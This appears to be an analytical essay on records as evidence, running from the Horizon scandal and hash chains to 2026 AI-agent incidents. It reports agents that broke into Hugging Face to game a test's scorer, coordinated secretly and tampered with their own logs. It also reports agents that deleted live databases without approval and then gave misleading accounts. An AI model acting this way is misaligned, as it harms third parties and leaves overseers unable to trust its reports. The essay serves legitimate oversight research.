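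"Working properly" is also hard to define for a large program. The experts in the civil case agreed that Horizon was robust compared with other systems but would still suffer faults. Fraser took a harsher view of the version used until 2010, but the presumption would be a problem even if the experts were right. Horizon had produced more than three million sets of monthly branch accounts. Suppose that bugs created a false shortfall in one set out of every 10,000. Horizon would have been right 99.99% of the time, but there would still have been more than 300 false shortfalls. Auditors would investigate those accounts in particular, so the system's overall accuracy is weak evidence that a disputed figure is correct.

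The Post Office then treated convictions as evidence that Horizon was reliable. In January 2012 its board heard that the business had won every prosecution in which it had relied on Horizon's integrity. But many defendants had pleaded guilty without seeing any record of Horizon's faults, so the courts had never tested the system in their cases.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested concentrating on evidence that software generates and leaving out routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. A shortfall calculated by Horizon would count as software-generated evidence. The distinction seems sensible, because a calculated figure depends on far more code than a stored message does.

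Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* concludes from *Hamilton* that nobody should assume computer records are always accurate. A reform narrower than a return to the 1984 rule could address this by making prosecutors hand over a list of the system's known errors, and a list of who could alter its data, before using a disputed record. The Post Office was already ignoring its duty to disclose, so another duty might not have changed much. It would have found it harder to ignore a rule that excluded the record from the trial until the defence had those documents.

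### How a hash chain detects a change

Legal rules decide who has to prove that a record is reliable. Engineers have a partial solution to a different problem, detecting whether someone changed a record after the system wrote it. Most designs start from a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short string called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change produces a different one.

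In a hash chain, the software hashes each entry together with the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, and || means writing one item directly after the other. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts with an agreed value, h_0.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand. A toy function that works the same way puts the previous hash and the new entry side by side as one number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose a branch takes in £120, £76 and £45, and the starting value is 11. Someone later changes the second entry to £176, so the branch appears to be £100 short.

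| Entry | Original | Calculation | Hash | Altered | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 11120 mod 97 | 62 | 120 | 11120 mod 97 | 62 |
| 2 | 076 | 62076 mod 97 | 93 | 176 | 62176 mod 97 | 96 |
| 3 | 045 | 93045 mod 97 | 22 | 045 | 96045 mod 97 | 15 |

If the person changes only the amount, a checker will calculate a hash of 96 for the second entry but find 93 in the log. If the person replaces the 93 with 96, the third entry fails, because its hash should now be 15 and the log still has 22. The person would have to keep replacing the hash of each later entry in the same way.

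The toy function has a serious weakness because adding 97 to an entry leaves the remainder the same. Someone could change £76 to £173 without affecting any hash. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, and systems that use it rely on the assumption that nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

### Why an outsider needs the last hash

The chain has only three entries, so the person altering it can complete the change by replacing 22 with 15. The false log then passes every check. A computer takes longer to rebuild a chain with a million entries, but the task is no harder in principle, because the calculation involves no secret.

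Someone outside the organisation can prevent this by keeping a copy of the last hash. If a court, a customer or a public timestamping service received the number 22 on the evening the branch made the entries, a log that ends in 15 cannot be the same log. The outsider doesn't need to see the entries, which makes keeping a copy easier to accept when the entries are confidential. The copy also exposes a log that someone has cut short. If the operator deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, but it ends in 93, not the 22 in the outsider's copy.

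An operator who gives an outsider a hash of the log every evening can still rewrite that day's entries before handing it over. The outsider also has to be independent in practice. If Fujitsu had kept both Horizon's log and the only copy of its last hash, an engineer with access to both could have replaced them.

### Three designs for AI systems

Ojewale and colleagues built a small program that records events in the life of a language model, such as training runs, releases and the approvals behind them. It chains the entries with SHA-256 from a fixed starting value, the word "GENESIS". A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. This catches a careless edit, but someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate the chain from "GENESIS" so that it passes the check. Their fuller design allows for digital signatures and for storing hashes with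 an outside service. They acknowledge that the log establishes the order of events but not their causes.

Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, a log from which nobody can delete entries, a hash chain, and a signed log. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The recording system with the median delay of 8.3 milliseconds is on the top level. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But an operator who holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original, so an outsider is still needed.

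They also report that a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They note that the scan measures security, not the quality of the logs. The two are connected, though, because an attacker who can run commands through an agent's tools may also be able to reach its log.

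In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Zhang's system, PunkGo, stores its log in a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, PunkGo supplies only one neighbouring hash at each level between that entry and the root. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. Checking an entry in a simple chain might require recalculating thousands of hashes.

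PunkGo mainly protects the log from the agent, which must send its actions through PunkGo and cannot edit the entries. It does not protect the log from a person with full administrator rights, who can stop the program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Fujitsu's engineers had the same kind of power over Horizon. Zhang acknowledges this limit and names outside copies of the root and secure hardware as parts of the remedy, but PunkGo doesn't yet include either. On a personal computer, the person with administrator rights is usually the owner. The log could therefore help an owner find out what an agent did, but it would be weaker evidence if the owner were accused.

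### A hash chain in a post office

Suppose Horizon had chained its entries and printed the day's last hash on a slip for each sub-postmaster to keep. If Fujitsu had later edited or deleted one of that day's entries, the recalculated hash would not have matched the one on the slip. The sub-postmaster would have had evidence of tampering that neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office controlled. The slip would not have shown the original amount, so correcting the account would still have required an old copy of the data.

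A hash chain doesn't detect bugs that write false entries. In July 2017 Horizon processed a customer's £100 payment twice, charging the branch £200 but crediting the customer with only £100. The extra charge would have passed a hash chain's verification, because nobody altered it after Horizon wrote it. The false agent records in Dai and colleagues' experiment passed verification for the same reason. A valid chain could even mislead a jury that took "nobody has changed this entry" to mean "this entry is true".

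To find the extra £100, someone would have had to compare the branch's account with the customer's. Horizon did compare many of its transactions with the records of banks and other companies, which is probably more useful than a hash chain against this kind of error. But the experts agreed that mistakes in other companies' data had also caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

A hash chain also cannot recover an event that the software never recorded. If Fujitsu had chained its privileged-access logs between 2009 and 2015, it would have had a tamper-evident record of when engineers logged on and off, but not of what they changed. Numbering the entries helps to reveal deleted entries, but not actions that were never logged, because those leave no gap in the numbers.

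A transaction inserted by an engineer would have been harder to catch than an edited one, because it would have joined the end of the chain like any other entry, under the sub-postmaster's name. The slips could have helped a little by showing that the entry was added between one evening's hash and the next. If the branch had been closed that day, this would have been strong evidence that someone else had made the entry.

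A signing key held only in the branch would have been a better protection. A Fujitsu engineer could still have inserted a transaction, but could not have signed it with the branch's key. The signature would identify the key but not the person using it. An assistant using a terminal where the sub-postmaster had logged in would have produced the same signature, and so would a faulty terminal that recorded the wrong amount.

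## The Hugging Face intrusion: detailed records read late

The Post Office often prosecuted people without opening the keystroke data that Fujitsu held. In 2026, two AI companies also left detailed records unread while their systems were doing harm. In the better-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in July. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' commands and written reasoning, but did not connect its agents with the intrusion until a week after it ended.

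### Two alerts before the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and each was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving messages for each other on an internal server in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this.

On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The report gives no reason. Agents in ExploitGym are meant to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test going as planned.

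A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had disabled the server. The responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and closed the gaps they had found. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board.

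OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance. The staff who handled the June alert had found the board more than a week earlier, but their finding apparently never reached those leaders.

Both alerts came from tools that monitor networks and servers, and staff looked for a network or server fault. They could have learned from the transcripts what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI was monitoring some agents' written reasoning at the time, but mainly that of agents its own staff used for coding. It accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

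### Actions without an author

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July the company announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could describe the intruder's actions in detail because it had a log of more than 17,000 events. It also recognised that the intruder was a system of AI agents working from many short-lived machines, but it did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

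Hugging Face's later account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, so the evidence went beyond the records of its own servers. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also quotes an observer who noticed that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The observer inferred that the agent was exploring cautiously, not trying to break things. That is a fair reading of the agent's behavior, but it doesn't explain what the agent was looking for.

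On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later OpenAI received a third alert, about agents' activity in its own cloud systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours, but at that point they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff found the connection on 20 July. Among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, they discovered login credentials for Hugging Face and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because it knew that its intruder had taken them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says the best detail of the story is that OpenAI learned it was responsible while trying to warn the victim. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.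 The server name alone would not have shown whether OpenAI was the source of the attack or another victim.

The two companies made the link by comparing records, but OpenAI might have been able to make it alone. When it later assembled transcripts for outside investigators, it found relevant ones by searching for terms such as Hugging Face's web address. The same search on 16 July would at least have found some runs worth reading. Hugging Face could not have run this search because it had no access to the transcripts. After Hugging Face told the public that an unidentified AI system had attacked it, any company testing agents could have checked its own runs, but OpenAI first asked whether it was itself a victim.

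### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and the evidence they could see changed a great deal between visits.

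| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Over 90% of the agents' message-board activity |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the main days of the incident that mentioned the message board's address. The investigators also had the board's contents, more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

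The investigators checked the final set by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that sent them. For 93 messages they found the exact command that sent the message, and for six more they found an agent that had probably sent it. This is good evidence that the set is missing few of the board's users, but the check could not have revealed an agent that took part without using the board.

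Even these transcripts lacked a time for each action, which the shop's six-line refund log had. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. In tests against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

With a fuller set of transcripts, the investigators also corrected mistakes. They had taken the word "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they realised that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had handed out hundreds of tasks to others. They also first learned on this visit that some agents had tampered with parts of their own records, apparently in small tests, although the investigators couldn't rule out cases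 they had missed.

### AI models as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would have needed about 22 years to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. The other model was responsible for most of the activity, but the investigators could not question it because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access.

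The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first had made the episode sound too serious, partly because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

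The investigators checked samples by hand, but the readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often had to trust it. They saw no reader lie to them, but said they might have missed it. They believe a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

Reviewing a much smaller record went better for Hugging Face, which used AI agents to go through its log of the attack and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. LEDGER, released in August 2026, is meant to make long traces easier to review.

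### Why the agents did it

The transcripts included the agents' written reasons, which were missing from Hugging Face's log. An AI reader labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for new arrivals. By its count, 97 had written about getting information on, or access to, the software that scored their test, 89 about finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 about helping other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get credit for tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

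OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for the solutions. If so, hiding the answers better would help prevent another attack, but if the agents wanted to understand the scorer, it would be more useful to remove impossible tasks and tell agents how the scoring works. The investigators' version rests on more detail, but they acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate. Both versions assume that the agents' written reasoning reflects what produced their actions, which a transcript cannot prove.

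The transcripts are stronger evidence that the records contained readable warning signs. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but carried on because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. In all 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. When Hugging Face announced that it did not know whose model had attacked it, OpenAI's files already described the attack at length in plain English.

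### Anthropic's search of old runs

OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests, as described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the following day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

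Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. The third had not replied when Anthropic published its account. Without the transcripts, these organisations might never have learned what had happened. But the transcripts went unused for up to three months before Anthropic reviewed them and found the incidents in two days.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Spot checks would probably have missed them, because a reviewer who chose 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including even one of the six. Anthropic found them because it looked specifically for signs that Claude had reached the internet.

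Before July, a reviewer might have read one of the six in full without seeing a problem. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, believed this too. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Anyone who trusted the prompt could have mistaken the attack on the real company for good performance in the exercise.

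In all four runs of that exercise, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly. A network log would have been especially useful because it would have shown connections to outside addresses, whatever was in the prompt.

### Reading in time to act

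OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of written reasoning to training runs and tests of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitor finds something worrying. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after studying the incident, so those methods may work less well on behaviour it has not seen before.

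An earlier alert would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion either. Staff received the alert of 27 June two weeks before the intrusion and let the run continue. OpenAI now also requires staff, in the most serious cases, to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have reversed the default in June, when the on-call staff seem to have needed a good reason to stop the run.

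### When the company under scrutiny holds the evidence

OpenAI describes the intrusion as an unintended result of routine safety testing. It says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype never meant for release, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It also says the incident did not affect customer data and that the protections in its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's values. These explanations may be right, but the companies hold most of the evidence for them.

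The outside investigation did not fill this gap, because its questions covered the agents and not how OpenAI's staff had handled the alerts. The only detailed account of the decision on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI, which made the decision. OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had requested. The investigation postponed three topics from METR's earlier description of what an independent investigation of such an incident could look like: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

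OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to include thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private version, and they paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

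This is the main argument for investigators who do not need an invitation. An investigator with a legal right to the transcripts could have asked for the complete set on the first day and questioned the on-call staff about June. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave the outsiders a lot of information, but they could not impose consequences.

The argument for cooperation is that it produced results quickly. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they reported gaps, and gave them enough data to test whether the final set was nearly complete. A company that expected a legal fight might have released less data and taken longer to release it. Anthropic says it is discussing a review by METR that would include all of its transcripts. METR would then not have to rely on the company's selection, but its access would still depend on the company's invitation.

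## The PocketOS database deletion: an agent's account of its own reasons

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote down their reasons while they worked. In a smaller incident three months earlier, the explanation that most people read was written after the damage, at a user's request. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had deleted the database and published its answer as a "confession".

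### One request and one token

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It found an API token, a key that lets a program act on someone's account, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, to delete the storage volume that held the live data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

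In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab repeats the command from Crane's post and confirms that Railway received it with a valid token and carried it out. This confirmation is stronger evidence than Crane's post alone because Crane had already contacted lawyers, and Railway was a possible opponent in a lawsuit. Neither company's account includes the raw log, and only Crane gives the nine-second figure.

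The token identifies an account but not who or what used it. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses from the command line. Abdelwahab says Railway's API treated the request like one from an engineer's command line or an automated script. Railway's record alone would therefore have pointed to Crane, much as Horizon's records pointed to the sub-postmaster when a Fujitsu engineer inserted a transaction. To attribute the deletion to the agent, an investigator would also need to find the same command in Cursor's history.

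Crane and Railway disagree about how much access the token gave. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything on the account. Abdelwahab says Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that this one had the broadest access available, but accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's files could show which kind of token Crane created, but not whether Crane understood what it could do.

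When Crane first described the damage, he wrongly believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, and PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data two days after the deletion, within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive connecting with Crane. According to Abdelwahab, the request had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, and the company keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

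A Railway employee also gave the impression that such data could not be recovered. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April. The employee replied that the same API command deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the website. That may have been true for this customer, but anyone who applied it to PocketOS would have given up too early. Railway has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions made through the API.

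Nobody approved the deletion. Crane writes that Railway asked for no confirmation, and nothing in his post suggests that Cursor did either. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from a British accountancy body, states that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. Crane does not mention this in his post. Even if he was watching, he had no chance to refuse the command if he saw it only as it took effect.

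### What the confession contains

The agent opens its answer with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", in quotation marks, and then says that it guessed. It explains that it assumed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, did not check whether other environments shared the volume, and did not read Railway's documentation. It ends by listing its failings under the words "I violated every principle I was given".

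Crane presents the agent's answer as the agent "on the record, in writing". Someone could check some of its statements, but nobody can check the rest from the answer alone.

| Statement | Where an investigator could check it |
|---|---|
| It did not read Railway's documentation | The agent's tool calls before the deletion |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Crane's messages and the task instructions |
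| Its rules prohibited the deletion | The full text of the rules |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | Reasoning written before the request, if the harness saved any |

Even the statement about the rules is open to doubt. The only rule quoted at length in the answer prohibits destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command. The answer extends the rule to the deletion on the grounds that deleting a volume is far worse than the git commands in the rule. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the model supplied it afterwards. Crane says PocketOS also had its own safety rules, and an investigator would need their exact wording to decide whether the agent broke one.

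Readers have also disagreed about whether the confession's opening words were the agent's own. ICAEW tells its members that Cursor swore when Crane asked for an explanation. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* treats the line as an instruction to the agent, which the agent was quoting. The quotation marks support Gizmodo's reading, and if it is right, someone at PocketOS probably wrote the most quoted words in the confession.

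The answer also covers only the agent's failings. It does not mention that Crane's token was in a file the agent could find, or that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately while its website waited 48 hours. Gizmodo doubts that anyone should expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately just after it has helped cause a disaster. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and used the confession mainly as evidence against Cursor's safeguards. He hardly needed it for that, because the deletion had already shown that the safeguards didn't stop the command.

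### Why the answer is new text

A language model generates text one token at a time, calculating each token from the text before it. When Crane asked his question, the harness would have sent the model a prompt containing its instructions, some or all of the earlier commands and results, and the question. The model calculated its answer from that prompt. The harness stores text, so the model had no stored explanation of the earlier command to look up unless it had written one at the time.

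If Crane had pasted the same history into a different model and asked, "Why did you do that?", that model would probably have written a similar apology, although it had deleted nothing. It would have had the same rules against guessing and running destructive commands, the same record of a destroyed database, and the same owner demanding an explanation. Live Science adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, which would push the answer further towards what an angry user seemed to want.

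The agent's confession may contain real information about its earlier step, because the same model wrote it. When the model processed the history again, it repeated much of its earlier calculation, and its answer could have drawn on the results. This has some support from experiments in which researchers planted concepts directly in models' internal activity and the models sometimes noticed. But in some of these tests, models that noticed a change still named the wrong concept. A reader therefore has no way of telling which sentences in an explanation written afterwards reflect the earlier step.

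A model's explanation of how it did a calculation can be very different from how it actually did it. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* recounts how Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku how it had added two numbers. The model described the method taught in schools, adding column by column and carrying the one. But when the researchers inspected its internal activity, they found that one part of the calculation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model had given a good description of how people add, which is what it had read about. Nobody could have caught the error from the text, since both methods give the right sum.

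Citing an agent's motives also doesn't explain much if an observer could have found a motive for whatever it did. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on explaining AI behaviour, imagines an agent that ignores a limit on its authority. Afterwards an observer can write that the agent cared more about finishing the task than about the limit. If the agent had stopped, the same observer could have written that it understood and respected the limit. "I guessed instead of verifying" has the same problem. Agents routinely act on unverified assumptions, and if the volume had contained only test data, nobody would have asked about this one.

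Guesses about causes can still end up in official-looking records. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the agent acted "after misinterpreting a routine task". The entry is labeled as AI-generated and doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. A regulator counting incidents by cause might file this one under misinterpretation, although nobody has published evidence from before the deletion that would distinguish a misread task from, say, a misleading volume name.

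### Replit: a statement that someone could test

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, another agent destroyed data and then described its own conduct, and in that case the user tested part of its account. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had been trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build programs by describing them. During a freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

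The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Either way, a user who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, so its confession was right about the deletion. It was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which Lemkin could check by trying to recover it. He had no similar way to check whether the agent had panicked. A model can write "I panicked" because people write that after accidents, and the word suggests that alarm at an empty result caused the deletion, which an engineer might waste time trying to fix. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows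 now, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the deletion instead of relying on them.

### Three places where a reason can appear

The agents in the PocketOS and Replit incidents wrote their confessions after they had acted. Logs can also contain reasons written before the action. An investigator needs to know when the model wrote each reason, because a sentence can influence only the text that follows it.

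A model writes its reasoning before it acts. In a hard coding task, the reasoning may run to thousands of words as the model lists options, notices errors and changes course. This text is in the prompt when the model generates the command, so it can affect the command. But it does not have to, and a model can write a page of argument for a choice that something else had already determined. The log may also contain only a summary, since several AI companies do not show users the full reasoning.

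A rationale field is a space in a log or tool request where the model must give a reason. Line 3 of the refund log, "Item returned within 30 days. Policy allows a full refund", is an example. These fields are convenient for auditors because every action gets a short, searchable explanation. But the model must write something even if its prompt contains no good reason, and it may tailor what it writes to the person who approves the request.

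The position of the reason field matters too. If the shop's software asks the model for the payee, then the amount, then the reason, the model has already written customer 7714 when it gives the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the choice. If the software asks for the reason first and requires the model to name the customer who placed the order, the model might write "Order 58213 belongs to customer 7741". It would then be less likely to write 7714 as the payee, and if it did, an auditor could find the contradiction. Even then, the reason field would be evidence about the payee only if the software's question was about the payee.

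An explanation written afterwards cannot have affected the action. It can still give investigators leads, because the model has the history in its prompt and may point to a line they would have overlooked. In the PocketOS case, an investigator could check the sentence about shared volumes by asking Railway whether the staging and live environments shared one.

### The hint experiments

Written reasoning is the most promising of these texts, so researchers have tried to measure how often it leaves out something that changed the result. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked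 whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

The score is a fraction:

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

The researchers also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Averaged over six kinds of hint, the score was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had produced it. Some hints said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the sort of thing an auditor would most want to know. Claude mentioned those hints 41% of the time and R1 19%.

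The reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than the reasoning that mentioned it, which suggests that the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

The researchers also trained models on questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded the models for giving that answer. The models learned to give it more than 99% of the time. In most of these settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases, and sometimes wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

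These models are now old, and answering a quiz question with a hint in the prompt is much easier than running a company's servers. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a coding agent in 2026. The main result still applies, though. Reasoning can be fluent, relevant and detailed while leaving out the fact that changed the answer.

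### How training can hide a shortcut

Training can also change what a model writes about shortcuts. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by continuing to take them without writing about them.

A transcript's value as evidence therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which the transcript doesn't record. If a transcript mentions no shortcuts, the model may have taken none, or its training may have discouraged it from writing about them.

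### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model may also leave something out because it didn't need to write it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains, for example by leaving out a topic when told to. Both abilities make written reasoning less useful to a reader.

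Models became better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict unseen text) fell. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Control over written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text generated by other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for what an overseer cares about, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

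This is awkward because lower perplexity is one of AI companies' main goals. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and asks every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

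A model can leave out steps of its reasoning without being deceptive, just as a person who can add two numbers at a glance doesn't write out the carrying. But auditors who depend on written steps will have less to read as models improve, even if the models become no less honest.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Investigators should still consider written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models which reason in human language offer a rare opportunity, because overseers can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that this method will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method does. They recommend using it alongside the others, and ask developers to consider how their decisions might make it less effective.

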